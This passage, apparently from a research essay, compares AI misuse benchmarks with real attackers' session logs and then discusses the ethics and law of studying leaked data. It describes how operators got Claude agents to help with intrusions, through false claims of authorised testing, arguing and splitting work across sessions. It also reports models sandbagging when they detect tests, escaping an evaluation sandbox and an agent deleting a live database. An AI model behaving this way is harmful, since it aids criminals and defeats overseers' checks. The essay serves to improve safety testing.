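$$57 + \frac{463}{2} \approx 290$$

different requests. A model that refuses one member of a group will probably refuse the rest, so a refusal rate based on all 520 looks more precise than it is.

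Golchin and Wetter also write that even minimally capable adversaries rarely use such overt language, but they didn't examine any attackers' logs. The break-in logs mostly support their claim. According to SC Media, the attacker in the Mexican case presented the work to Claude as bug hunting. The OALABS intruder claimed to be doing authorised testing, and many operators in Cisco Talos' August 2026 analysis of prompt logs, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, claimed to own the target.

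The leaks from consumer services don't support the assumption that people disguise harmful requests. Users of Muah.ai described the sexual abuse of children in plain terms, and the OALABS intruder was also direct when asking how to profit from stolen data. How openly people state a harmful purpose probably depends on what they need to tell the model. Someone who wants a sexual image has to describe it, whereas someone who wants a list of open ports on a server doesn't have to mention a crime. Overt requests are therefore a reasonable test for an image generator or a companion app, but a poor one for a coding agent.

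### Long projects and simple excuses

Benchmarks that use single requests also miss how long operators work with a model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that real misuse often consists of questions that look harmless on their own, and models its tests on strategies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports. Its main example is the Las Vegas explosion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores whole sequences, each of which splits a harmful goal into three to 13 smaller requests, with a median of seven. A harder version may insert an innocent request between any two harmful ones.

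These sequences are still short compared with the 1,088 prompts in the Mexican case, and much tidier. Operators in the logs spent much of their time on things that didn't work. The bulk mailer's sessions were full of repairs, the Aurora gang's agent failed at most commands on the first attempt, and the Bissa operator used Claude to find out why a scanner missed targets. A request to fix a memory leak looks the same for a spam system as for a hospital's booking system, so a safeguard has to recognise what the whole project is for.

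Troubleshooting also gives the model more chances to refuse. A test that scored only the first answer would not count later refusals, such as those that hindered the operator with the hijacked televisions. That is a single case, and a skilled programmer would have needed the model less.

Operators mostly used simple methods of evasion. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks in its collection, though some operators did more than make a false claim, for example by dividing the work between sessions.

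Microsoft's red team came to a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Academic researchers have developed attacks in which software uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that will defeat its safeguards, but the red team found that basic techniques often work as well or better. The paper also cites a study of 100 phishing pages that seemed to have fooled an automatic detector, many of them through tricks as simple as cropping or stretching a logo.

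Elaborate attacks still belong in tests for two reasons. Operators who work hard at evasion may also work hard to hide their logs, so the collections could easily under-represent them. Operators also had little need for elaborate attacks while a plain excuse worked. If providers start demanding proof of permission, some operators will presumably try harder, and logs from 2026 will be a poor guide to what they do.

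### What text answers can miss

The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test that avoids several of these assumptions. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to make an employee transfer money. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote an initial request and a follow-up for each stage. They did this for three types of criminal: a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. Every set of 12 prompts had an openly malicious version and an innocent-sounding one. The total was therefore

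$$3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 12 = 216$$

prompts. The team put them to 14 models, some at several settings, with and without added instructions meant to disable the safeguards. This produced 20,088 evaluations, each of which they ran five times.

Another model graded the answers for "actionability" on a scale from 1 to 6. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for use 4. A score of 5 required a tool that could carry out the task with some human oversight, and a 6 required one that needed almost none. Of all the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Among answers from models with their safeguards removed, 22.5% scored 4 or more.

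These results match the logs on evasion. The innocent-sounding prompts raised the actionability score by 0.86 points on average, while the instructions meant to disable safeguards made no credible difference.

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provide fairly little help with these crimes unless the criminal makes an extensive effort to get round the safeguards. That is a fair conclusion about written answers, but it may understate how much an agent can help. Very few answers scored 5 or 6, which they attribute to the limits of current models, but the study used text conversations, where the models could describe an attack but not carry it out. In the winter before the paper appeared, Claude Code ran thousands of commands against Mexican government systems. An agent used by one of the Talos operators, a Brazilian tester, issued more than 500 commands, read the results and fixed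 its own failures.

Red-team results and logs can differ widely for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted actionability score of all the models for innocent-sounding prompts, 1.45, yet the Aurora gang used it to map victims' networks and search them for passwords. The low score may still be accurate, because fraud and network intrusion are different tasks and the model's safeguards may handle fraud better. But it doesn't establish that the model is safe inside an agent.

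Because the prompts were also fixed in advance, the models were easy to compare, but the simulated criminal never argued with them, whereas several operators in the Talos collection overcame a model's objections by arguing.

The 88.5% is also a share of answers, and a criminal may need only one good one. If each answer independently had a 5.6% chance of being ready for use, the chance of getting at least one from 12 prompts would be

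$$1 - 0.944^{12} \approx 50\%.$$

The real share is probably lower, because the useful answers came disproportionately from the altered models. But half the prompts were openly malicious, which lowers the average score, and few of the hackers in the logs wrote prompts like that.

The evidence could also overstate how much AI helps criminals. Mai and colleagues did not include a control group that used a search engine, so a highly rated answer may have offered little that a criminal couldn't find elsewhere. Security firms are also more likely to publish cases in which an agent accomplished something, which biases the logs towards those cases.

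Newer tests let the model act. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine models as agents that operate a phone. Most of the models rarely refused, and they succeeded more often at misuse that looked ordinary, such as online fraud. The study used 1,381 samples to measure refusals of single steps but only 50 to test the models on real devices, which suggests that realistic tests take much more work.

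### Ordinary crime and catastrophe

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, draws on press reports of 191 real cases from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used abilities available to anyone rather than attacking the AI systems themselves. The most common goals were manipulating opinion (27%), making money from products or content (21%) and fraud (18%). These percentages seem to be shares of the 249 tactics found in the cases, so a case that combined three tactics counts three times as much as a case with one.

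Cyberattacks accounted for only three of the 249, whereas the logs from 2026 are full of break-ins. Models had become much better at hacking by then, but the study also relied on news reports. Journalists can watch a fake video of a politician, but they can't see what a hacker types to an agent. The same limitation also affects the study's finding that only two real-world cases involved compromising an AI system. The logs contain many examples of people getting round a model's safeguards, which Marchal and colleagues count as a compromise and acknowledge may often go unreported.

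Both sources suggest that most misuse is ordinary. Cisco Talos found spam, fraud, cryptocurrency mining and stolen passwords, and the leaks from consumer services contain mostly sexual material. Marchal and colleagues, who hoped their findings would help testers choose more realistic cases, found that impersonation, especially of public figures, was the most common tactic. That finding might have changed the decision of the interviewee who gave fake celebrity news a low priority.

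Some tests do cover ordinary crime, such as AdvBench, which includes identity theft and insider trading. A focus on catastrophe is more typical of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the trials on biological threats. Those tests concern harms that could be far worse than anything in the logs, so the rarity of such harms does not by itself make the tests a mistake.

### The case for testing unseen harms

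A red-teamer can accept all these contrasts and still reply that red-teaming is meant to find harms before they occur. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly distinguish benchmarks, which measure harms that people already recognise, from red-teaming, which explores what a model's new abilities might make possible. In one operation, they got a model to play a scammer and connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software. This let them study an automated telephone scammer without waiting for a criminal to build one.

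Logs also lag behind models. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no logs of that model's misuse, and the decision may be hard to reverse if the company publishes the model's weights.

Tests can reveal an AI ability before criminals are known to have used it. Cisco Talos refers to an incident disclosed by Hugging Face and OpenAI, in which models in an evaluation with relaxed safeguards escaped from their isolated environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and broke into working systems. The incident alerted defenders to a danger that no collection of criminals' logs had shown them, but it also showed that a test can itself do damage.

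Rare catastrophic misuse may never produce a public log. Someone planning a biological attack might run a model on a private computer, and a provider or government that discovered the plan might keep the records secret. Even a very unlikely attack can matter a great deal. One with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people would have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but a decade of logs would most likely contain no such attack. Finding no cases in a sample only limits how common they can be.

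This reply is persuasive only if the tests can detect rare dangers, and fixed benchmarks mostly can't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without any harmful answers should change a reader's mind. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial produces harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ the chance if the risk is acceptable. After $n$ independent trials without harm, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

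$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a dangerous model gives one harmful answer in 1,000 prompts, and an acceptable one gives half as many. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that it is the dangerous one fall by only 23%. Benchmarks are much better at detecting harms that occur once in 100 prompts. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with that rate of harm below 5%. The calculation assumes independent trials, but some of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates. If those count once, it has about 290 different requests, slightly fewer than the 299 needed.

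A skilled red team can learn far more from each attempt than a benchmark can from each prompt. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of getting harm from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. A single failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine, while a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts for the same reduction at the rates above. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by only a third, so a high success rate is a poor measure of a red team's value. These rates are illustrative. To find the real ones, a team would have to try its campaign on models already known to be acceptable or dangerous.

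Kaur also requires the test to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. The defence of red-teaming therefore justifies searching for harms that nobody has seen, but it doesn't excuse unrealistic tests of spam, fraud or break-ins, when testers can see in the logs how people carry them out.

### Turning a log into a test

Testers could build a more realistic test from a log of a real crime, such as that of the television operator who claimed to be testing a home network. They would first replace names, network addresses and passwords with invented ones, using the same replacement throughout so that the conversation still made sense. They would need to choose the replacements carefully, because a model can use identities as evidence. It may recognise a real company's domain and doubt that the operator owns it, but an obviously fake domain could reveal the test. Kaur notes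 that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

The tester would then keep the structure of the task, including the files, error messages, stored instructions and order of requests. Replaying the operator's messages to a new model wouldn't be enough, because the operator was responding to what the old model wrote. If the new model asks for proof of ownership, the operator's recorded complaint about a bug makes no sense as a reply. The tester could instead start at important points in the log, such as the first mention of televisions, and let the new model continue from there. The tester could also have a second model play the operator. That would test how the new model responds to persistent argument, but the second model might be more or less persuasive than the real operator.

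Next, each harmful task needs a legitimate partner, because a model can also fail by refusing honest security work. In the television example, the partner could be a network engineer with the same request and files that show real ownership of the devices. If $b$ is the share of legitimate tasks that the model completes and $h$ the share of harmful ones, a simple measure of its judgement is

$$D = b - h.$$

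The score is the share of legitimate tasks a model completes minus the share of harmful ones it completes. A model that completes 90% of the legitimate tasks and 20% of the harmful ones scores 0.7, and a model that refuses everything or helps everyone scores zero. In some logs, the early messages don't show whether the user is a consultant or an attacker, so the tester should record a model's request for proof separately from a refusal.

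A program should check what happened, for example whether the tool contacted devices outside the permitted network, because the agent's own report isn't reliable enough. The timing of the harm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that in many of its completed sequences, the agent had already done something harmful several requests before the one labelled as harmful. A safeguard that raised the alarm at the right moment would then appear to have raised it too early.

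#### Who has done this

No group appears to have published a test built directly from criminals' recovered session logs, but several have completed parts of the process. The nearest example is Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, who rebuilt 96 reported incidents involving AI agents. For each one, they made an offline copy of the situation and a matched control without the hazard that the report blamed. They ran agents built on five current models in both versions and measured

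$$\tau = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{no hazard}].$$

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared the database. In a reconstruction of the incident, agents destroyed live data in about half of the sessions. In the control, where tests used a temporary database, none of the 15 sessions lost data. Across the whole collection of rebuilt incidents, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

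Code determined the outcome of each session from the final state of its environment. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on how the replications were built. A second set, built without sight of the first, produced harm in 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33 in the originals. The replications cost $3.28 each to build, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to similar work on misuse.

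Wang and colleagues worked from public reports, 76 of which needed correction when checked against better sources. Where a report omitted details such as the model or its standing instructions, they used neutral defaults. A session log would often supply those details. The larger difference is that most of their cases were accidents. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In an accident, removing the shared database makes the agent's action safe, but in misuse the operator wants the harm, so the matched control would have to change the operator's permission and keep the technical task the same.

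*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* contains 582 harmful sequences and 583 benign ones, but the harmful ones start from a list of written attack goals. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does use real logs, about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identities removed, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. But the study concerns misbehaviour by models rather than users, and it excludes traffic from Codex and OpenAI's API, where much of the agent-driven hacking would appear. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had collected forum posts in which users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. These posts are closer to deliberate misuse but don't involve agents.

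Publishing a log-based test in full would also let developers train their models to pass it and let attackers copy its methods. Mai and colleagues give their prompts only to verified researchers who ask for them. A tester could instead publish some cases, keep the rest private, and compare a model's scores on each set. A much higher score on the published cases would suggest that the model had learned those cases without becoming better at recognising misuse.

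## Ethics and law of research on leaked data

Before studying an attacker's log or building a test from it, researchers have to decide whether to read it at all. The people who appear in a stolen database or a gang's chats did not agree to take part in research. Several ethicists accept such research under strict conditions, which tend to permit the study of some files in a leak but not others. The law is stricter in some areas, especially on sexual images of children, which most researchers may not possess even to check a published claim.

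### Is stolen data still private once it is online?

Researchers often defend their use of a leak by saying that anyone can already download it. *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*, by Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, sets out the positions of a 2012 panel on this question. David Dittrich, a security researcher who sat on a university ethics board, argued that private data posted online by thieves "is still private data". US research rules define private information partly by what people could reasonably expect when they provided it, and a later theft doesn't change what they expected. Dittrich also worried that if researchers could skip ethics review by calling stolen data public, people might steal data to supply them.

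Joseph Bonneau, who studied leaked passwords, thought such data had too much scientific potential to ignore. He suggested adapting the practices of researchers who find software flaws, which include doing no harm, telling the affected company and seeking outside review. This approach suits passwords fairly well, because a researcher can delete the usernames and still learn how people choose passwords. It suits chatbot conversations less well, because someone who has told an AI companion about their job, town and marriage may be recognisable without a name.

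The other two panellists set conditions. Sonia Chiasson would allow the use of stolen data only if it could not conceivably harm the victims. Stuart Schechter would ask whether the great majority of the people in the data would consent, and whether the benefits to society outweigh the harms. Schechter's test works for patients or customers, but hardly any member of a ransomware gang would consent to research meant to stop the gang. Researchers could apply the test only to the innocent people in a leak, though they might have to read much of it to identify them.

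Schechter also showed how research can create a harm that the theft did not. Suppose researchers use stolen medical records to train a program that predicts mental illness. Anyone with the records could run the program on the patients named in them. Similarly, if researchers trained a program on a companion app's stolen database to recognise likely child abusers, anyone with the database could use the program to produce a list of supposed abusers, many of them wrongly identified.

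### What researchers do in practice

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examined 28 works on stolen or leaked data, from password lists to diplomatic cables. Two had approval from an ethics board, two said they were exempt, and 24 did not mention a board. Both approvals came about because the researchers had also surveyed people, not because they used leaked data. Thomas and colleagues had chosen works that discussed ethics, which suggests that ethics review was even rarer in the wider literature.

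They also collected the defences that researchers gave and replied to each.

| Defence | Reply |
|---|---|
| Others have published research on this data | The earlier work may have been unethical, or may have used the data differently |
| The data is public | New methods can identify people whom the raw data did not |
| The harm has already happened | This holds only if researchers identify nobody and store the data securely |
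| Criminals already use the data | This can justify research that prevents more harm than it causes |
| The research needs this data | This is a good defence if the benefit is large enough and the research adds no harm |

Privacy is a weaker objection when a leak exposes an institution. Scholars have used leaked American diplomatic cables to study arms sales and tobacco smuggling. Thomas and colleagues note that transparency about states and companies can check their power. A ransomware gang has no good claim to keep its crimes secret either, but its chats also contain other people's secrets and details of its members' private lives.

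More recent papers discuss ethics unevenly. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviews all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and finds no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Most of those 839 were technical papers that did not study people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics.

Leaked logs can fall between these groups because they contain information about people, but the researchers recruited no participants. An ethics board may decide that such a project is outside its remit. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a notorious study in which researchers tested whether they could slip security flaws into the Linux operating system. The volunteers who maintain Linux had not consented, yet the ethics board at the researchers' university decided that the study did not involve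 human subjects. Many computer scientists rely instead on the Menlo Report, a US government guide to research ethics, but the Department of Homeland Security has archived it without replacing it.

### The six conditions

Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, argue that researchers who use hacked data must justify it even where the law allows it. According to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, they treat such research as unethical by default and allow exceptions after a formal review. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) describes their six conditions:

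1. **Uniqueness.** The researchers show that they could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
2. **Risk and benefit.** The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
3. **Consent.** Identifiable people give informed consent. If that is impossible, the risk must be minimal and the benefit obvious.
4. **Traceability.** The researchers record how and where they obtained the data.
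5. **Privacy.** They say when they have used identifiable data without consent, and how they protected the people in it.
6. **Ethics review.** An ethics board assesses the project.

Ienca gave a slightly different list in ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. He left out consent and said that research must not put anyone in the data at greater risk than the hack already did. This rule is stricter than weighing harms against benefits, because it forbids adding even a small risk to one person for the sake of a large benefit to others.

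In *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2016), Poor and Davidson describe wanting to study the crowdfunding site Patreon when hackers published the entire site, including private messages. At first, one of them thought the data was now as public as a newspaper archive, while the other had several ethical objections. They eventually decided against using it, partly because they could not separate public from private information without risking seeing the private part. They also concluded, "We want this data, but we don't need it", since they could collect most of it from Patreon's public pages.

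Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, defend a study of two hacked platforms used by the far right, the forum Iron March and the social network Gab. The study looks for online behaviour that might precede violence. To ask for consent, the researchers would have had to identify the users, which could have distressed people who had since left the movement and exposed the researchers to harassment. Their university's ethics board waived consent. In return, the researchers promised to replace usernames, to study patterns instead of individuals, and to avoid direct quotations, which a reader could trace with a search engine.

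Their case is strong on public benefit and on consent. However, Gab still operates, and they say they need the hacked copy partly because Gab blocks automated collection and restricts it in its terms of service. In effect, they are using the proceeds of a crime to avoid breaching a contract. They could reply that the hacked copy also lets them compare public posts with private ones, which nobody could have collected from the public site. But the private posts are the most intrusive part of the data.

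### Two cases compared

Whether research on leaked data is acceptable can depend heavily on the type of leak, as two cases show. A hacker took the database of the companion service Muah.ai, which ties sexual prompts to email addresses. In the other case, an intruder's directory that reached OALABS Research held session logs of the attacks, files about the victims and the history of an innocent developer.

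| Condition | Muah.ai database | Intruder's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Met for questions about this service's users | Met for this attack, doubtful for attacks in general |
| Risk and benefit | Doubtful | Met for the attack sessions |
| Consent | Impractical, and asking could expose users | Possible for the developer and the victims, not for the intruder |
| Traceability | Weak, as the hacker is anonymous | Fairly good, as the server's owner gave the files to the analysts |
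| Privacy | Hard, because conversations can identify people | Achievable if analysts set aside other people's files |
| Ethics review | Essential | Essential, though a security firm may have no board |

#### The companion database

The closest precedent is the 2015 hack of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Waldek and colleagues link attempts to expose its users to broken relationships, imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality, and suicide. They found only one academic study that used the data, but there were others. Research Whisperer's *Ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) quotes a team whose ethics board granted an exemption because the data was publicly available, the researchers had anonymised it, and they reported only aggregate measures. Anonymisation and aggregate reporting are good safeguards, but Dittrich's argument implies that the board should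 not have counted the public availability of stolen data in the study's favour.

Muah.ai's users could suffer similar harm, and people might also accuse them of crimes. The benefit would be a useful estimate of how many of the service's accounts requested sexual content about children, but it would reveal little about the users of other AI services.

Chiasson suggested that researchers might seek consent after the fact, since stolen files often include email addresses. But an email about someone's sexual conversations could reach a shared inbox or reveal the breach to a spouse. Including only people who consented would also make the estimate of misuse unreliable. If people who had made illegal requests were a tenth as likely as others to agree, the study would miss most of the behaviour it was meant to measure.

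The conditions might allow a small team to count types of request once someone outside the team has replaced the addresses with random codes, but they would not justify reading one user's full history out of curiosity or publishing excerpts from it.

#### The intruder's directory

Ienca and Vayena define hacked data as data obtained through illicit access to a computer. The intruder's prompts do not fit that definition, because the server's owner copied them from their own machine. The victims' files and the developer's sessions in the same directory do fit it, because the intruder had stolen them, so they need very different treatment from the prompts.

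Dates help analysts separate the developer's sessions from the intruder's. Sessions from before the break-in on 2 February 2026 belong to the developer, and those added after the intruder copied the server on 16 February belong to the intruder. Analysts need to sort one by one only the sessions from the two weeks in between. OALABS had to examine some of the developer's material to work this out, but once analysts know the dates, they have no reason to read the rest.

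Consent is also more realistic here, because the analysts could ask the parties whose interests most need protection, one developer and about 14 companies. The companies also benefit from the research because they learn how the intruder got in. The attack sessions therefore meet the conditions much more easily than Muah.ai's conversations do. The developer's web-design work does not meet them, because it isn't needed to answer any question about AI misuse.

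### Why "no other way to get the data" is the hardest condition

Researchers can meet most of the other conditions through careful work. To meet this one, they have to prove that no alternative exists, and whether one does depends on how they phrase the question. No other source can show what Muah.ai's users typed in 2024. But if the question is whether people ask AI companions for sexual content about children, Permiso had already answered it with a honeypot, without using anyone's stolen conversations. Narrowing the question makes it easier to call the data unique but usually reduces the social benefit.

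Claims that no alternative to leaked data exists can also turn out to be wrong. Password researchers long argued that only leaks could supply realistic data, but Poor and Davidson describe how another team later devised a way to share password statistics safely and persuaded Yahoo to release them for 70 million users. An AI company could share counts of abusive requests in a similar way. Researchers should therefore at least ask the company before they use a leak, as Poor and Davidson did with Patreon, although Patreon did not reply.

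For attacks by AI agents, the obvious alternative is the material that providers and security firms publish. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contains detailed case studies, and Cisco Talos has a large collection of attackers' prompt logs. Neither is a full substitute. A provider's case studies are not an independent check on that provider, so a researcher who wants to test Anthropic's account of its safeguards needs logs from another source. The Talos collection also comes from attackers' mistakes, so a researcher who used it would still be relying on exposed logs.

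The condition would be more useful if it were less absolute. Thomas and colleagues quote a German law, predating the current EU rules, that allowed research on personal data if the alternative would take disproportionate effort. An ethics board could likewise ask whether researchers could answer the question well enough with any less intrusive source, and require them to list the sources they tried.

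### What the law forbids

One project can be subject to the laws of several countries, including those where the researchers work, where the servers are and where the people in the data live. An ethics board's approval cannot make an illegal act legal, but Thomas and colleagues point out that it can help show that a researcher had no criminal intent, and may shift some of the legal risk to the university.

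#### Unauthorised access

Ienca told ETH News that scientists may generally analyse hacked data posted online if they took no part in the hack. Downloading the data is less clearly legal, because some countries might treat that as possession of stolen property. Ienca knew of no case where prosecutors had charged a scientist for this.

Researchers who collect the data themselves run a greater legal risk. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and Thomas and colleagues warn that such laws can apply even where there was no technical barrier. Opening an exposed server could therefore be an offence.

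In 2010, a group found that an AT&T web service returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the device's identification number. A few addresses would have been enough to prove the flaw, but the group collected 114,000 and gave them to a news site without telling AT&T. One member received a 41-month prison sentence, though an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

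US law has since become somewhat more favorable to researchers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to use a database do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy concerns finding and fixing security flaws, which does not obviously include studying strangers' prompts. It also does not bind state prosecutors or other countries.

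Session logs create a further risk because they often contain working passwords and access tokens. A researcher who tries one to see whether it still works may commit the same offence as the intruder. CloudSEK's work on Aurora used recovered keys to view ransom negotiations, and anyone who wants to repeat that work should take legal advice first.

#### Sensitive and criminal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data, which can include pseudonyms and IP addresses. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about a person's health, sex life or political opinions unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has clearly made public, which does not include data published by a thief. Another covers scientific research that has a basis in law and suitable safeguards. Researchers would nearly always need an Article 9 exception to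 use conversations from a companion app.

Article 10 of the GDPR may also apply to gang chats and attack logs. It allows only public authorities, and others whom the law specifically authorises, to use data about criminal convictions and offences. British law extends this restriction to alleged offences, so it could cover a spreadsheet that links handles to break-ins even before anyone has been charged.

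The GDPR does not require researchers to contact everyone in a huge dataset if that would take disproportionate effort. According to Thomas and colleagues, researchers must then protect those people's interests and publish what data they hold and how they use it. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Abuse images

The ban on possessing CSAM restricts researchers the most. Thomas and colleagues find that Britain, the United States and Germany all make possession an offence, generally without an exemption for research. The defences are narrow. Britain's Criminal Justice Act 1988 protects someone who had a "legitimate reason" for possessing an image, but a researcher might have to prove this in court. US federal law protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

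The American ruling that protects possessing AI-generated images at home when they show no real child would do little to help researchers. They seldom work at home on a single collection of known origin. The leaked collections from image generators mixed generated pictures with photographs of real people, so researchers can't tell whether a file shows a real child until they open it.

The law prevents most researchers from checking some of the most serious claims about AI misuse. Nobody outside the authorities could lawfully have copied GenNomis's images to verify Fowler's description of them. The leaks from Cuties AI and My Lovely AI contain links to images alongside the prompts, which creates a less obvious risk, because clicking a link downloads the image to the researcher's computer. Where local law permits possession of such text, a researcher could count the prompts that request abuse,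 but could not lawfully open the images to check whether the service had produced what was requested.

An authorised organisation such as the Internet Watch Foundation could examine a random sample and publish the totals. Automatic matching against known abuse images would be a poor substitute because it misses newly generated images.

### Safeguards that fit operator logs

Researchers can reduce most risks by copying less. Someone who wants to know how often an agent refused needs the prompts and replies, not the customer database the agent stole. A program can extract those fields before anyone reads the files, and the researchers can then delete the rest. They should encrypt the extracted data and set a date for deleting it.

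Redaction has to cover the text as well as the obvious fields. A session log may contain a victim's name in a folder path, an error message and a screenshot. Researchers can replace each real name with the same invented name throughout, and paraphrase passages that would identify someone. A second person should then try to identify the people in a sample, because people who redact a text tend to overlook clues they already know.

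Notifying victims is more urgent in research on attacks than in most research, because stolen passwords may still work and an intruder may still have access. Researchers should warn the affected companies before publishing, and tell the AI provider about stolen access tokens so that it can revoke them. They should also notify the people whose accounts the intruder took over, since a provider's records may link those people to the attacks.

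Thomas and colleagues describe a case in which researchers held such information but had no clear way to act on it. In 2012 an anonymous person took control of 420,000 devices with default passwords, used them to scan the internet and published the results. Two researchers who studied the scan realised they could identify some of the vulnerable devices. They kept the addresses confidential while they looked for an ethical way to deal with them. Four years after the scan, criminals exploited the same kind of weak password to build the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

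Users of a companion app need a more discreet warning. Have I Been Pwned shows sensitive details only to people who have verified that they control the email address, so that a suspicious partner or employer doesn't see them.

Other researchers cannot check the findings without some access to the data. A team can provide it through controlled sharing, either by letting verified researchers read the files on site or by running other people's code on the data and returning only the results. Only four of the 28 works that Thomas and colleagues examined discussed controlled sharing. Waldek and colleagues obtained the Gab data from Distributed Denial of Secrets, an archive of leaks that restricts that dataset to verified journalists and researchers. A similar archive for session logs would let outsiders check security firms' claims without putting victims' passwords online.

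Safeguards should also cover the people who read the logs. Waldek and colleagues limited how long team members spent viewing extremist material and arranged mental-health support. People who classify descriptions of child abuse would need at least as much protection.

### When publication helps criminals

Criminals read leaks too. KELA found that members of the Gentlemen gang had studied Black Basta's leaked chats and shared screenshots from them. They wanted to know whether Black Basta had sent its phishing emails widely through Microsoft's systems or had first taken over a company's mailboxes and used them to write to colleagues. The screenshots described how to judge a victim's revenue, find its systems and test stolen passwords on them. They also showed a Black Basta member rejecting generic phishing templates in favour of short, natural messages like those a colleague might send.

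KELA concludes that The Gentlemen treated the leak as a practical playbook. The gang's own chats support this, and it did experiment with hijacked mailboxes. But the chats don't show how many attacks succeeded because of the leak, or whether the gang would have learned the same methods elsewhere. The gang also didn't need researchers' reports, because an unidentified leaker had published the raw messages and the gang could read the original Russian.

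How much harm research adds depends on what criminals can already get. A summary of chats that have been online for a year gives a Russian-speaking gang little new information, though an English translation might help others. Releasing raw session logs would add much more harm, because most have never been public and they contain working attack code, exact prompts and the corrections that made a failed attack succeed. The argument that "the data is already out there" therefore supports research on Black Basta's chats far better than releasing the OALABS directory.

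Withholding everything would also cause harm. The Gentlemen learned about hijacked mailboxes from details that companies can also use to learn to distrust an unexpected attachment from a colleague's real address. Researchers can publish the method in enough detail for defenders to recognise it, and send exploit code and exact prompts privately to those who can block them. They can also describe, with little risk, a common cover story such as authorised testing, because many attackers already use it.

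The Gentlemen leak contained a screenshot of an extortion email with what looked like patients' medical information. The gang was threatening to contact people connected with the victim. A researcher who reposted that image without redacting it would expose the patients and carry out part of the gang's threat.

Publication can also make future evidence worse. Each report about recovered session logs reminds attackers to delete theirs. Careful attackers will do so first, so later collections may contain an even larger share of careless ones. This is a reason to omit details of how analysts found a particular server, but not to withhold the findings.

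### Should researchers name suspects?

Fadilpašić reports that the OALABS files contained many clues to the intruder's identity and whereabouts. Publicly naming a suspect might warn future victims, and it may seem the only way to hold the suspect accountable if they live where the police will not act. Journalists name people for these reasons, but they usually ask the person for a response first and have an editor and a lawyer check the evidence.

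A log can easily implicate the wrong person. The intruder worked through a stolen Claude installation, so a hurried analyst could have mistaken the innocent developer for the attacker. A résumé on a criminal's server might be stolen or fake. Unless Muah.ai verified the email addresses in its database, some may belong to people who never used the service. A prompt in that database does not prove that its author abused a child. People have a right to the presumption of innocence. Thomas and colleagues cite the killing of suspected drug users and dealers in the Philippines as an example of what can happen when data identifies suspects.

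Researchers should normally give identifying evidence to the police and the provider, and use a pseudonym in print. Once prosecutors have publicly charged someone, repeating the name adds little harm, but researchers should still say that the charge is unproven.

A threat to a particular person calls for faster action. Waldek and colleagues promised to report threats to public safety, but noted that removing identities limits what they could tell the police. Removing them protects users whose posts are merely hateful, but in a companion database it could prevent researchers from reporting someone who describes abusing a real child. An independent person could keep the list that links codes to addresses and release a single entry if the team finds evidence of a child in danger. The ethics board should set the threshold for release before anyone starts reading, because a researcher who has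 just read such a message will find it hard to judge calmly whether it describes a fantasy or a crime.
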